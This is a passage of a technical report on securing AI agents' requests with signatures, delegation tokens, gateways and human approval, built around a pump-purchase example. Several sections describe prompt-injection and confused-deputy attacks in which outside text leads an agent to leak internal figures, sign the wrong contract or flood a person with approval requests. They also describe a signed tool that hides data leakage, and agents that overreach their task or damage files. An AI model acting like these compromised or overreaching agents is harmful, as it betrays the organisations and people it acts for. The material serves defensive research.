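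The proxy can check the agent's signature and then add its own over the altered request. In the example, the proxy's signature expires after 60 seconds. The order system can verify that signature, but it must trust the proxy to relay the agent's request accurately, which gives up much of the protection signing was meant to provide. Alternatively, the operator can configure the order system with the public host name so that it can rebuild the original signature base. This preserves the agent's signature, but a configuration mistake could lead the system to accept requests meant for another service.

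Checking timestamps also depends on accurate clocks. The aiAuthZ gateway accepts a message within 300 seconds of its timestamp by default, so if a user's computer runs six minutes slow, the gateway will reject even messages that arrive immediately. A wider window would tolerate the slow clock but give a thief longer to reuse a captured request. DPoP can avoid this tradeoff by having the server issue a nonce that contains its own time, which the agent returns inside the signed proof. The server then measures the delay by its own clock and can ignore the agent's. Issuing the nonce may require an extra exchange of messages.

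Single-use values protect against repeated requests only if the server remembers which values it has seen. Suppose the supplier runs three servers behind one address, and each keeps its own list of used values. Someone who captures the signed order, perhaps from a gateway's log, could submit it to all three before it expires. The supplier would then record validly signed orders for 1,200 pumps, worth $108,000. Fett and colleagues accept that strict single-use checks are not always feasible when servers share no memory, and Kodathala gives the same warning about running several copies of the aiAuthZ gateway. A server that loses its list when it restarts has the same weakness until the old requests expire.

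Legitimate retries can also duplicate an order. If the connection drops before the supplier replies, the agent can't tell whether the order arrived. Fett and colleagues recommend a new proof for every retry, so the second attempt will pass the replay check as a new request. The agent should therefore include the same purchase order number in the signed body of each attempt, so that the supplier's order system can recognize the duplicate.

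The most serious failure is a server that doesn't check signatures. A request without signature headers is still valid HTTP, and a program can process it normally. Backman and colleagues describe developers who disable the check while debugging, and operators who turn it off because legitimate requests keep failing. Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because a correctly signed order succeeds whether or not the server checks it. Backman and colleagues recommend also sending invalid signatures and confirming that the server refuses them. For the pump order, useful tests would include a changed quantity, a missing signature, a valid signature from an unknown key and an exact copy of an earlier order.

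## When does a request that crosses a trust boundary need stronger proof?

A *trust boundary* is the line where a request passes from systems one party controls to systems another party controls. The purchasing agent's order for pumps crosses one when it goes from the manufacturer to the supplier. The supplier needs the order signed because it cannot inspect the manufacturer's systems and may later have to prove what it received. Neither reason applies to the manufacturer's own stock database, which the agent also queries while buying the pumps. Smaller boundaries also separate a single party's programs and services, since an intruder in one could attack the next.

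| Boundary | Who could forge or alter a request | Who can revoke a credential | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between processes on one machine | Any program that can read the agent's files or memory | The machine's administrator, who can also stop the agent | The machine's owner |
| Between services of one operator | An intruder in another service or a gateway, or a dishonest administrator | The operator, for all its services at once | The operator |
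| Between organizations with a contract | Insiders or intruders at either company, or at a gateway between them | The company that issued it, which must then warn the other | Whichever company the contract names |
| Between strangers on the open web | Anyone | The issuer, if there is one; a site can block a key, but the sender can make another | Usually whoever acted on the false request |

The last column is the least certain. Otsuka and colleagues find that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent exceeds its mandate. Two companies with a contract can agree in advance who is responsible, but a supplier that ships pumps to a stranger may never find anyone to sue.

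### Inside one operator's systems

Signatures rarely help between processes on one machine, because a program that can change the agent's messages can often read its key file too. A greater danger is how much the agent can access. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops login standards, warns in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) that agents on a user's device inherit access to local files, browser sessions and the employer's credentials. It recommends giving the agent its own identity and short-lived tokens for each task, neither of which requires signing every action.

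Phones are an exception, because they run software from many companies. Huawei's assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and WeChat is adding support for calls and messages that start from such an assistant. A request between two apps can therefore pass from one company's software to another's without leaving the phone.

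A workload credential and mutual TLS are usually enough between services run by one operator. When the purchasing agent queries the stock database, the agent's certificate identifies the calling program. If a thief copies the private key, the manufacturer can stop renewing the certificate and tell every service to refuse it. The manufacturer also owns the records at both ends, so it doesn't need evidence that would convince an outside arbitrator. Signing each query would add work and new ways to fail, and probably nobody would ask to see the signed records.

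This case for lighter proof is weaker if a gateway decrypts the query in transit, because mutual TLS would not reveal a change made there. The manufacturer must then either trust the gateway or sign the important queries.

Supporters of *zero trust* object that an internal network should never be trusted. *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST's guide to the subject (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), advises organizations to assume that an attacker is already inside. It compares a conventional network to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint mingles freely near the gates. An intruder who gets past a company's outer defenses can likewise move from one service to the next. The guide also calls for a separate access decision for each request and warns against assuming that every request after a successful login is equally valid. These recommendations can sound like an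 argument for signing every action.

But a service can make a new decision about each request without a new signature. Rose and colleagues call for authenticating every connection and encrypting all traffic, but they allow access to be granted for a session, and the requester may have been checked only "sometime recently". The stock database can therefore take the agent's name from the mutual TLS connection and check each query against that agent's permissions. It would allow a query that reads stock levels and refuse one that tries to change them, even over the same connection. Rose and colleagues suggest that a service might authenticate the requester again when it asks for a new resource, modifies one or behaves unusually, and expect organizations to weigh this against usability and cost.

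Sharif (2026) takes the objection further in *Agent Identity Framework*, an individual draft that was due to expire in October 2026 and whose design includes per-action signing. Sharif argues that OAuth identifies and revokes a client application, not the individual agents running inside it. This is a fair criticism of shared credentials, but an operator can fix the problem by giving each agent its own workload credential. The operator can then identify a single agent in the logs and revoke its access without requiring any agent to sign every action.

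The zero-trust argument is stronger when a company's departments have separate systems and administrators. Finance, for example, may have to show an auditor that purchasing requested a certain payment. The two departments are then in much the same position as two companies with a contract, and a signed payment request would be useful to both.

### What the receiver lacks across organizations

The stock database accepts the purchasing agent's certificate because the manufacturer's own identity server issued it. The supplier has no such reason to trust that server. Sharif points out that the receiver also has no basis for accepting a key that the agent generates for itself.

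According to the OpenID Foundation, agents and tools have no identifier that works everywhere and no signed description of their keys, so companies mostly manage trust by hand, exchanging keys privately and keeping lists of approved senders. This is manageable with one supplier, but a manufacturer with 500 would have to contact all of them whenever it replaced a key.

The Foundation recommends a *trust anchor*, an organization that both companies already trust. For the pump order, this might be an industry association. The association signs a statement about the manufacturer, and the manufacturer publishes a signed list of its keys. The supplier's software follows the signatures from the association to the manufacturer and then to the agent, and can pick up new keys automatically. The association can also restrict which credentials the manufacturer may issue. If any step fails, the supplier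 should refuse the request rather than fall back on an old copy of a key.

OpenID Federation, one of the Foundation's own standards, works this way, so the Foundation has a stake in the advice. It has a good precedent in cable modems, which carry certificates that network operators around the world can check and revoke. But modems do a few standard things, whereas two companies' agents may not agree on what a permission means.

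Suppose the manufacturer's token includes the permission "orders:write". The manufacturer intends it to let the agent place new orders, but the supplier's system also lets anyone with that permission cancel existing ones. Every signature would verify, but the agent would have more authority than the manufacturer intended. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth has no mapping between its permissions and what agents can do. A2A doesn't provide one either because, according to Ghumare, it describes an agent's skills only through names, tags and examples. For now, the two companies have to define each permission in their contract or technical documentation.

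Even a shared definition may not settle whose permissions apply. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent serving a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. The agent might use only the permissions all twelve share, or any permission held by at least one of them. Existing systems have no standard way to express either choice.

The supplier may also be unable to see how the agent got its authority. A purchasing manager might instruct one agent, which hands the task to a second, which asks a third to place the order. The OpenID Foundation warns that the final service in such a chain may see only the last agent. The supplier would then have no way to know if the second agent had permission to collect quotes but not to buy anything.

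Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes putting the history into the token. Each step names who gave authority, who received it, when, and with which permissions. The supplier would check that:

- the steps are in chronological order
- it trusts the issuer of every step
- the agent that received authority in one step is the one that passes it on in the next
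- no step adds a permission
- the chain meets any other limits, such as a maximum length

The second check raises the common issuer problem again for each company in the chain. The proposal also makes separate signatures on the steps optional. Without those signatures, the supplier has to trust whichever server assembled the history.

### A three-agent chain in the Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each agent signs its own step. The token is made of blocks, and an agent that passes on authority adds one and cannot remove the earlier ones. The agent can do so without contacting a server, which suits helpers that exist for only a few seconds. Under OAuth, by contrast, only the authorization server can narrow a token's permissions.

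In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrating agent gives a research task to an analyst agent, which starts a short-lived helper.

| Block | Who signs it | Who receives authority | Tools allowed | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person or system that starts the task | Orchestrator | Any | $5.00 |
| 1 | Orchestrator | Analyst | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| 2 | Analyst | Helper | Search | $0.10 |

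The helper sends all three blocks with its request to a search service. The service finds the identity named in block 0, fetches its public key from a web address, and verifies the signatures on the whole chain. It then checks that every block allows the search tool, that no block raises a limit set earlier, that the token has not expired, and that the chain does not exceed the length set in block 0. If the analyst had added email to the helper's tools in block 2, the service would reject the token, because block 1 does not include email. These checks took less than a millisecond in Prakash's tests.

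Each delegation must also include a reason, such as "research query: climate policy trends". When the helper finishes, it can add a block with a hash of the result and the cost, which is $0.03 in the example. Prakash notes that the helper reports these details itself, so the signature shows who made the claim but not whether it is true.

The spending limits don't cap total spending, because each applies to only one token and the receiver doesn't keep a running total. If a purchasing agent with a $36,000 limit started five helpers and gave each the same limit, every token would pass the check, but the helpers could spend $180,000 together. The manufacturer's own software has to add up the orders.

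Prakash tried 600 attacks of six kinds on AIP, which rejected all of them. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. The other two were delegating beyond the maximum depth and leaving the reason blank, which an ordinary token has no rules against. The test is good evidence that the software enforces AIP's rules, but weaker evidence of how well AIP would resist an attacker who looks for ways around them. For example, a compromised agent could give a false reason, since AIP requires only that the field not be empty.

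AIP's first version also has no working system for revocation. It relies on tokens that last less than an hour, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires unless the connection provides further protection. The OpenID Foundation wants most agent tokens to expire within minutes, and suggests that companies use a common format to alert each other to security events. An alert could let the supplier refuse a stolen token before it expires.

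Another difficulty is that an attacker who takes over the website that publishes the public key for block 0 could replace the whole identity document. Prakash says the document's own signature would expose the forgery. That is true for a receiver that already knows the genuine key, but the attacker could list a new key and sign the forged document with it, and a supplier visiting for the first time would not notice. The supplier still needs a trust anchor or a key obtained some other way.

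An AIP token shows that an agent may place orders, but it doesn't cover the quantity in a particular order. Block 2 contains the helper's public key, so a supplier could also require the helper to sign each order with the matching private key. The two companies would then have proof of the helper's authority and the order's content, and a copied token would be useless by itself.

### Agent cards, WIMSE and signed web requests

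Three other efforts put signatures at different points in an exchange. A2A puts the signature on the card that describes an agent. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is writing standards for requests between services. Meunier and Major's draft on automated web traffic has bots sign their requests to websites.

| | A2A agent card | WIMSE HTTP signature | Signed web request |
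|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender signs | A description of the agent and its address | Each request, including any body | Each request, with the body optional |
| What the receiver learns | Whether anyone has altered the card | Which program sent the request, and its exact content | Whose bot is visiting |
| Status in 2026 | In a stable specification; signing is optional | Working-group draft | Draft |

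An A2A card is useful before the first request, when the purchasing agent needs the supplier's real address. To sign a card, the supplier's software puts it into a standard form and signs the result. The signature's header can include the key's name and a web address where the client can fetch the key. A client shouldn't trust that address without checking it, because an impostor could publish a false card that links to their own key.

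A2A has the widest support of the three. The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August 2026, says more than 150 organizations support it, but this doesn't mean most of them sign their cards. *Card Signing*, the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes signing and checking cards as separate options that developers have to turn on. Even a signed card doesn't protect the order that follows it. Otsuka and colleagues also find gaps in how A2A handles the lifetime and scope of tokens and the user's consent.

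WIMSE does protect the order. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) builds on the HTTP signature standard used for the pump order earlier. Each program has an identity token containing its public key and signs every request with the matching private key. The signature must cover the method, the path and the token. If the request has a body, the sender must also sign the body's hash, and the receiver must check that hash.

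The draft also lets a sender include an agreed name for the intended recipient, in case a proxy changes the host name. The recipient checks that the name refers to it. The sender can require a signed response too, and a server that cannot sign must then return an error.

Salowey and Sheffer offer this method for requests that cross several TLS connections, and for operators that lack the infrastructure to issue certificates. The group is also drafting two alternatives, a signed proof modeled on DPoP and a standard way to use mutual TLS. The mutual TLS draft was stable and close to a final round of comments within the group, according to notes from the July 2026 IETF meeting. The August 2026 HTTP signature draft lists one implementation, a proof of concept. Using HTTP signatures between two companies would also require an issuer that both trust.

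Signed web requests are meant for parties that don't know each other. A website can use the signature to tell a company's bot from an impostor, and perhaps to allow the real bot more visits. That is enough for reading public prices. For a $36,000 order from an unknown buyer, the supplier would also need a signature that covers the request body and some reason to believe the buyer will pay.

The zero-trust guidance offers little help here because Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public services from their principles. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 listed MCP tool servers in April 2026 and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replay. An agent that connects to one of these cannot verify who runs the server.

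*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for agents that don't know each other to authenticate. Each agent registers an identifier on a blockchain, and an issuer signs statements about what the agent can do. Before they work together, one agent sends the other a fresh challenge, which the second must sign with its private key and return with evidence of its current state, such as its workload. This makes it harder to reuse an old answer or present someone else's credentials. But Xu and colleagues assume that the issuer is honest, so the agent doing the checking still has to know which issuers to believe. If it recognizes none of them, it can confirm only that it is dealing with the same agent as before.

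### Agents that work on both sides

The purchasing agent has access to the manufacturer's internal systems and also talks to outsiders. Suppose the supplier's agent writes, "To offer you our best price, we need your current stock level and your budget." If the purchasing agent looks up both figures and sends them, the stock database receives an authenticated query from a program with permission to make it. The purchasing agent would then be what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that has been led to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

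Signing the query wouldn't help, because the agent really did send it. The manufacturer could use one agent to negotiate and another to read internal data, and give the first only the facts it needs, such as the number of pumps to buy. If a single agent must do both jobs, it should have a different credential for each side. The manufacturer could then remove the internal credential's access to budget figures while the agent is handling a message from outside.

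Outsiders may also ask the agent for more authority during a task. A2A lets an agent pause when it needs a credential or a person's approval, and the request can travel back through several agents. Ghumare warns that if the credential returns by the same route, every agent along the way can read it. The person should send it over a separate channel to the agent that needs it. That agent shouldn't assume the credential covers later messages in the same task.

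A related problem arises when an agent forwards an internal message outside the organization. Suppose a warehouse agent tells the purchasing agent over mutual TLS to reorder 400 pumps, and the purchasing agent forwards the request to the supplier. TLS leaves no proof that the purchasing agent can forward with the message, so the supplier cannot verify that the request came from the warehouse agent. By then, the warehouse agent may have stopped running, and it would be too late to ask it for a signature.

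The manufacturer can deal with this by using a gateway that checks the internal request, confirms that the purchase is allowed, and signs the outgoing order with a key the supplier knows. The supplier then has to trust the gateway to relay the request accurately, but that matters less if the contract makes the manufacturer responsible for whatever its gateway signs. The manufacturer should keep a record linking the order to the warehouse agent's request, in case it needs to investigate its own staff or software.

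The warehouse agent should sign the request from the start if the supplier must know where it came from, for example because the contract allows only certain departments to order. It should also do so if the message will pass through a third company, such as a purchasing broker, whose gateway neither side wants to rely on.

However, sending the full history to the supplier can reveal too much. Nagabhushanaradhya warns that delegation chains may expose an organization's structure. The reasons AIP requires could do more damage in a negotiation. If the warehouse agent's reason were "replace failed pumps before Monday's shutdown", the supplier would learn that the manufacturer was in a hurry and might raise its price. A border gateway can keep the reason in the manufacturer's records and send only the order.

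The gateway should also remove any internal bearer token from the message before sending it. If the purchasing agent forwarded such a token by mistake, someone at the supplier could use it to query the manufacturer's stock database, as long as the database was reachable from outside and the token had not expired.

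## What does a valid signature fail to prove?

A valid signature on an order shows that some software used the manufacturer's key, but not that anyone at the manufacturer wanted the order. An agent decides what to sign after reading text that outsiders wrote, and that text could lead it to sign an order the manufacturer didn't want.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to sign contract.txt, which contains the agreed terms for 400 pumps. The agent then reads a web page written to make it sign a different contract, and it signs that one. Keeping the key in a hardware keystore would not have prevented this. The agent is again a confused deputy, because an outsider has used its authority to sign.

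The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it saved usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy blames the compiler's having authority from two sources, its owner and its user, with no way to specify which it was using. His remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. By the same logic, an agent should receive permission to sign one particular contract rather than a general power to sign.

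Programmers can fix a confused compiler, but David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model is "inherently confusable". The model treats its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C recommends limiting the agent's actions in ways that don't depend on a model's judgment.

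Some newer models are much harder for attackers to steer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without extra safeguards. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running with full access, succeeded 19.03% of the time. Even the lower rate is about one success in 1,100 attempts, which may be too many for an agent whose key can commit a company to a contract.

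### Fixing the document before the agent reads anything

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, put a gateway between agents and a hardware keystore and tested it against prompt injection. They ran three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) through 12 attack scenarios, four times each with the gateway's checks and four times without, for 144 trials in each condition.

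The trials without checks used two baselines. When the attacker wanted a signature on the wrong file, the key stayed in the keystore and only the checks were off, which tested whether hardware alone prevents misuse. When the attacker wanted the key itself, the agent could read a file containing it, which tested whether moving the key into hardware prevents theft.

| Attacker's aim | Baseline condition | Successes at baseline | Successes with all checks | What stopped the attack |
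|---|---|---|---|---|
| A signature on a different file | Key in keystore, checks off | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 | Hash of the intended document |
| A signature before the real task starts | Key in keystore, checks off | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 | Hash of the intended document |
| The private key | Key in an ordinary file | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 | No key file to read |
| All attacks | | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 | |

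A check at the gateway prevented the wrong signatures. Before the agent reads anything, the operator computes *c* = hash(*m*) for the intended document *m* and registers *c* with the gateway. When the agent requests a signature on a document *m*′, the gateway passes the request to the keystore only if hash(*m*′) = *c*. The agent has no tool that can change *c*.

The agent's reasons for asking don't affect this comparison, so it works wherever the hostile text appears. In a separate test, Sambrook and Sovio put the text in a tool's description instead of in a document. Without the check, two of the three models signed the wrong file in 17 of 18 trials, while the third resisted. None signed it with the check.

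The experimenters told the agents to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model that had followed only 1 of 48 attacks, so the 18.1% doesn't estimate how often agents in general would fail. The zero is more dependable, but mainly because a different document has a different hash. The trials confirm that the gateway compares the hashes, but they don't test an attacker who bypasses it.

According to Sambrook and Sovio, an agent can get a signature without going through the gateway if it can run commands on a machine where a developer's ordinary signing tools use the same key. They advise giving people and agents separate keys.

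The gateway also uses a language model as a judge, which compares the user's request with details of the proposed signature, such as the file's name and size, without access to the document. To test the judge alone, the experimenters turned off the other protections, asked for a signature on contract.txt and had the attacker substitute another file. The judge blocked all 60 attempts when the substitute was called appendix_b.txt, but none when it was called contract_v2_final_approved.txt. With the second name, the attack succeeded in 44 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 without the judge. The judge can spare people some interruptions, but it can't guarantee that it will block an attack, because the attacker can choose the file name.

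Often the operator can't register a document's hash in advance because nobody knows yet what the agent will need to sign, as when the instruction is "process my inbox and sign anything that needs signing." The gateway then refers each request to a person and refuses it if nobody answers in time. In this setting, successful attacks fell from 56 in 60 trials to none, and the judge had approved every request that the gateway then held back. However, no person took part in the experiment. The attackers' requests timed out, and in a test of legitimate work the software approved the requests automatically. The experiment shows that the gateway refers requests to a person, but it didn't test whether that person would decide correctly.

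### How far the method extends

Sambrook and Sovio think the same principle could protect other actions. For example, an operator might fix a payment's amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. The principle requires someone to record the intended effect before outsiders' text can influence the agent, and the gateway to check the actual effect against that record.

The purchasing manager can't specify the full pump order at the start, because the price isn't known until the quotes arrive. Instead, one agent could collect quotes, and the manager could pick the offer of $36,000 for 400 pumps. The manager's software would then record the supplier, quantity and price, and the gateway would reject any order that differs. Similarly, a developer who has reviewed a patch can record its hash before an agent submits it, but this isn't possible when asking an agent to find and repair a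 bug, because the patch doesn't exist yet.

The manager could also make a looser commitment that allows up to 400 pumps for at most $40,000 from any of three suppliers. The agent could then finish the purchase without asking again, but a hostile page could still steer it to the most expensive of the three.

### What the person must see and sign

When nobody can fix an action's effect in advance, the usual fallback is *step-up approval*, an extra proof, normally from a person, required only for risky actions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is bound to exactly the action that follows. European payment rules already tie a payer's approval to the amount and payee.

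Many current systems don't meet these conditions. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first, since the agent may be able to write there too. Approval of a whole session fails the second. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building agents. They could test eight of them for whether approval was tied to the action, and four of those eight let the action change after a person had approved it. By their reading, none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. They also tested the forms that MCP servers can use to question a user. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical forms, because the server writes the text.

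Their own design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), would handle the pump order like this:

1. The agent sends the order to a gateway on a separate machine.
2. The gateway writes the order in a standard form that includes every detail, stores it and computes its hash, *h*.
3. The manager's phone displays a card that the gateway has built from the stored order. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
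4. If the manager approves, the phone signs *c* = hash(*label*, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*) with a *passkey*, a private key held on the phone. Here *label* marks the value as an approval, *id* identifies this request, *n* is a nonce, and *g* is the hash of any standing permission the manager grants at the same time.
5. The gateway verifies the signature and carries out the stored order once. If the agent has meanwhile sent a different quantity, the gateway refuses.

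Tying the approval to *h* is called *effect binding*, and it prevents changes after approval. In simulated attacks, attackers who changed the action or reused the approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, but never under ASU.

Binding doesn't help if the manager approves the wrong order, so the card also matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a hidden copy to an outsider. Kodathala and colleagues showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw the gateway's card, which listed both recipients.

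| Test | Agent's description | Gateway's card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded against a simulated approver who compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Attacks that 15 language models caught | 30% | 98% |
| Harmless requests that the models refused | 0% | 16% |

The simulated approver in the first row is better than any person, according to its designers. Another simulated approver believed whatever the agent wrote, and the card didn't help it until the experimenters removed the agent's explanation. Attacks then fell from 54% to 5%. The 16% refusal rate for harmless requests is probably an overestimate, since most of the refusals were objections to placeholder text that the experimenters had used in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

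The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted card on the agent's own machine. This is unsurprising, because no experiment let the attacker take over that machine's display. Kodathala and colleagues think a second device is worth using when the agent's machine may be compromised, or when someone will later need to prove the approval to others.

Even the manager's signature doesn't prove that the manager saw the order that was signed. The passkey signs *c* but doesn't display what *c* stands for, so the manager has to rely on the web page that shows the card. A deceptive page could show an order for 400 pumps and get a signature for 4,000. An arbitrator could then verify only that the manager's phone signed the larger order.

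### Approval fatigue

NIST warned about consent fatigue in August 2026, comparing agents that ask for approval too often to thieves who send login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. It added that reflexive approval undermines the accountability that approval was supposed to provide. If the purchasing manager taps "approve" without reading, the signature on the approval is no better evidence of intent than the agent's own.

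Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands by having 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is very large, though Anthropic published these results to justify making that check the default, and the testers may have had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects.

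Uninformative approval prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, approval was automatic, for example because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

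To meet NIST's objection, approvals should be few and tied to exact effects. NIST mentions approved "flight plans", which let a person review a set of actions together. Anthropic's usage figures give this some support, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. However, some users who reject a plan may want a different one without having noticed any danger.

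Asking people for approval less often is probably not enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they arose approved 40.3% of the prompts in which the agent was exceeding its task, while those who had written permission rules beforehand approved 66.8%. This shows that a person can set sensible limits and still approve most of the overreaching actions that their rules don't block. The comparison doesn't show that writing rules made people careless, because the second group saw only the actions that their rules referred to them.

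Which approval prompts remain also matters. In a simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, asking people to approve every action let 35% of attacks through, and asking only about amounts and new payees let 31% through. Most of the attacks in the second case used actions that no longer needed approval. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly people tire.

A compromised agent can also cause fatigue deliberately by sending one request after another. ASU allows one pending card per session and locks out an agent after three refusals, but 45% to 60% of such attacks still succeeded against a simulated person.

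The case for exact effects therefore seems stronger than the case for fewer prompts, though nobody has yet tested ASU's cards on people. The safest way to reduce prompts is to fix effects in advance. Once the manager has recorded the supplier, quantity and price, an order that matches needs no second approval, and the manager can give more attention to one that doesn't. For the prompts that remain, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether the person could undo the action.

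An automated reviewer could take over some of these decisions, but how well it works depends on the information it is given. The judge given only file names missed every plausible substitute, while the 15 models given ASU's full card caught nearly every attack. Anthropic's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

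### Signed tools that leak data

Software publishers sign their products too, and an agent's operator may accept a tool because it has a valid signature from a known publisher. That signature proves who published the code, but not what the code does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool worked, but it also contained hidden code that kept data from earlier tasks. When the agent later used it to send an invoice to an approved text-recognition service, the tool added some of that data to the request.

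MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defense from Meta, restricts the files and internet addresses a tool can reach. When the tool ran under this defense, direct transfers to an unapproved address were blocked in every trial, but the hidden code leaked data through the approved address in all three trials. The defense worked as designed, since it controls where a tool sends data but not what data the tool sends.

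In a larger test, Aun and colleagues ran 51 attacks three times under each of several defenses. With only a signature check and a fixed publisher key, data leaked in 114 of 153 runs. Restricting files and addresses and labeling the tool's replies by sensitivity reduced this to 51 runs. Restarting the tool for every call as well reduced it to 15. The remaining leaks could occur when a single call gave the tool two documents but the outside service was allowed to see only one.

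Their own method, *germline execution*, had no detected leaks in 153 runs. It starts the tool in a clean process that never receives user data. For each call, it copies that process and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. The copy that contacts the text-recognition service might receive an invoice but never the salary sheet from an earlier task. Hidden code can still run in that copy, but it has nothing secret to send. The system then discards the copy, so nothing carries over to the next call. A call that needs only one copy takes 10 to 49 milliseconds.

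Aun and colleagues wrote the malicious tools themselves and counted a leak only when they detected marker strings they had planted in the data. Germline execution also needs an operator to label the data and decide which destinations may receive it. It doesn't check whether a request is wanted. It would allow a command to delete the supplier list, because the command contains no secret data, and it would also allow an order for 4,000 pumps sent to the right supplier.

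## What does signing cost in time, hardware and money?

In software, the purchasing agent can sign its pump order in about a tenth of a millisecond, and the supplier can check the signature just as fast. Moving the key into hardware can make signing hundreds of times slower, depending on the device. Cloud companies rent faster hardware for a few dollars a month, so for most operators the largest cost is probably staff time.

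### Signing in software

Four designs for securing agents have published timings. In Rajagopalan and Rao's authenticated workflows, the agent signs every call it makes. In the Agent Identity Protocol, each agent signs the authority it passes to the next. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes a certificate that lists an agent's tools and stops working if the list changes. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP that gives tool servers certificates and adds a message authentication code to every message.

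| Design | Machine | Algorithm | Operation timed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated workflows | 8 cores, 16 GB of memory | ECDSA | Making one signature | 0.102 ms |
| Authenticated workflows | Same | ECDSA | Checking one signature | 0.089 ms |
| Agent Identity Protocol | Apple M3 Max | Ed25519 | Making, passing on and checking a token during a task with two model calls | 2.35 ms of a 2,749 ms task |
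| Certificate-bound tools | Apple M2, 16 GB of memory | Ed25519 | Checking the certificate and tool list, then writing a signed log entry | 0.62 ms |
| AttestMCP | Not stated | HMAC-SHA256 | Checking the server's certificate and one message | 8.3 ms the first time, 2.4 ms once the client has stored the certificate check |

ECDSA and Ed25519 are widely used digital signature algorithms, while HMAC-SHA256 produces message authentication codes.

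Only Rajagopalan and Rao report the time for the signature separately. In Zhou's design, adding a signed entry to the log takes 0.448 of the 0.62 ms. Checking an entry's signature takes 0.032 ms, and creating a signature usually takes no longer, so most of the 0.448 ms is probably spent writing the entry to storage. Rajagopalan and Rao's software writes its log in the background, so calls don't wait for storage, but a crash could lose the latest entries.

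AttestMCP is the slowest of the four, though it doesn't sign messages. On a first message, the certificate check takes 4.2 ms, the authentication code 0.3 ms and the check for repeated messages 0.1 ms. These add up to 4.6 ms, less than the total of 8.3 ms. The figures are medians, so they needn't add up exactly, but the surrounding software probably accounts for much of the difference.

All of these delays are short compared with a call to a language model. In the test of the Agent Identity Protocol, the two model calls took 1.0 and 1.7 seconds on average, and the protocol added less than 0.13% to the task's total time even in the slowest runs. That figure comes from only ten runs, but the gap is so large that more runs would hardly change the conclusion.

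Signing can take longer than the call itself when an agent uses a tool on its own machine. In *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) timed calls to a test tool that returned whatever it received. The typical call took 0.01 ms when the calling program and the tool exchanged text directly and 0.39 ms over HTTP. They estimated about 30 ms for a tool on another machine in the same region, based on typical network delays. In October 2026 they withdrew a different analysis from the paper because they couldn't trace its numbers to any records, but they did not withdraw the timings.

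The next table adds one signature and one check, 0.191 ms in total, to each kind of call. The timings come from different machines, so the results are approximate.

| Call | Time without signing | Increase from signing |
|---|---|---|
| Local tool, direct connection | 0.01 ms | About 20 times as long |
| Local tool over HTTP | 0.39 ms | 49% |
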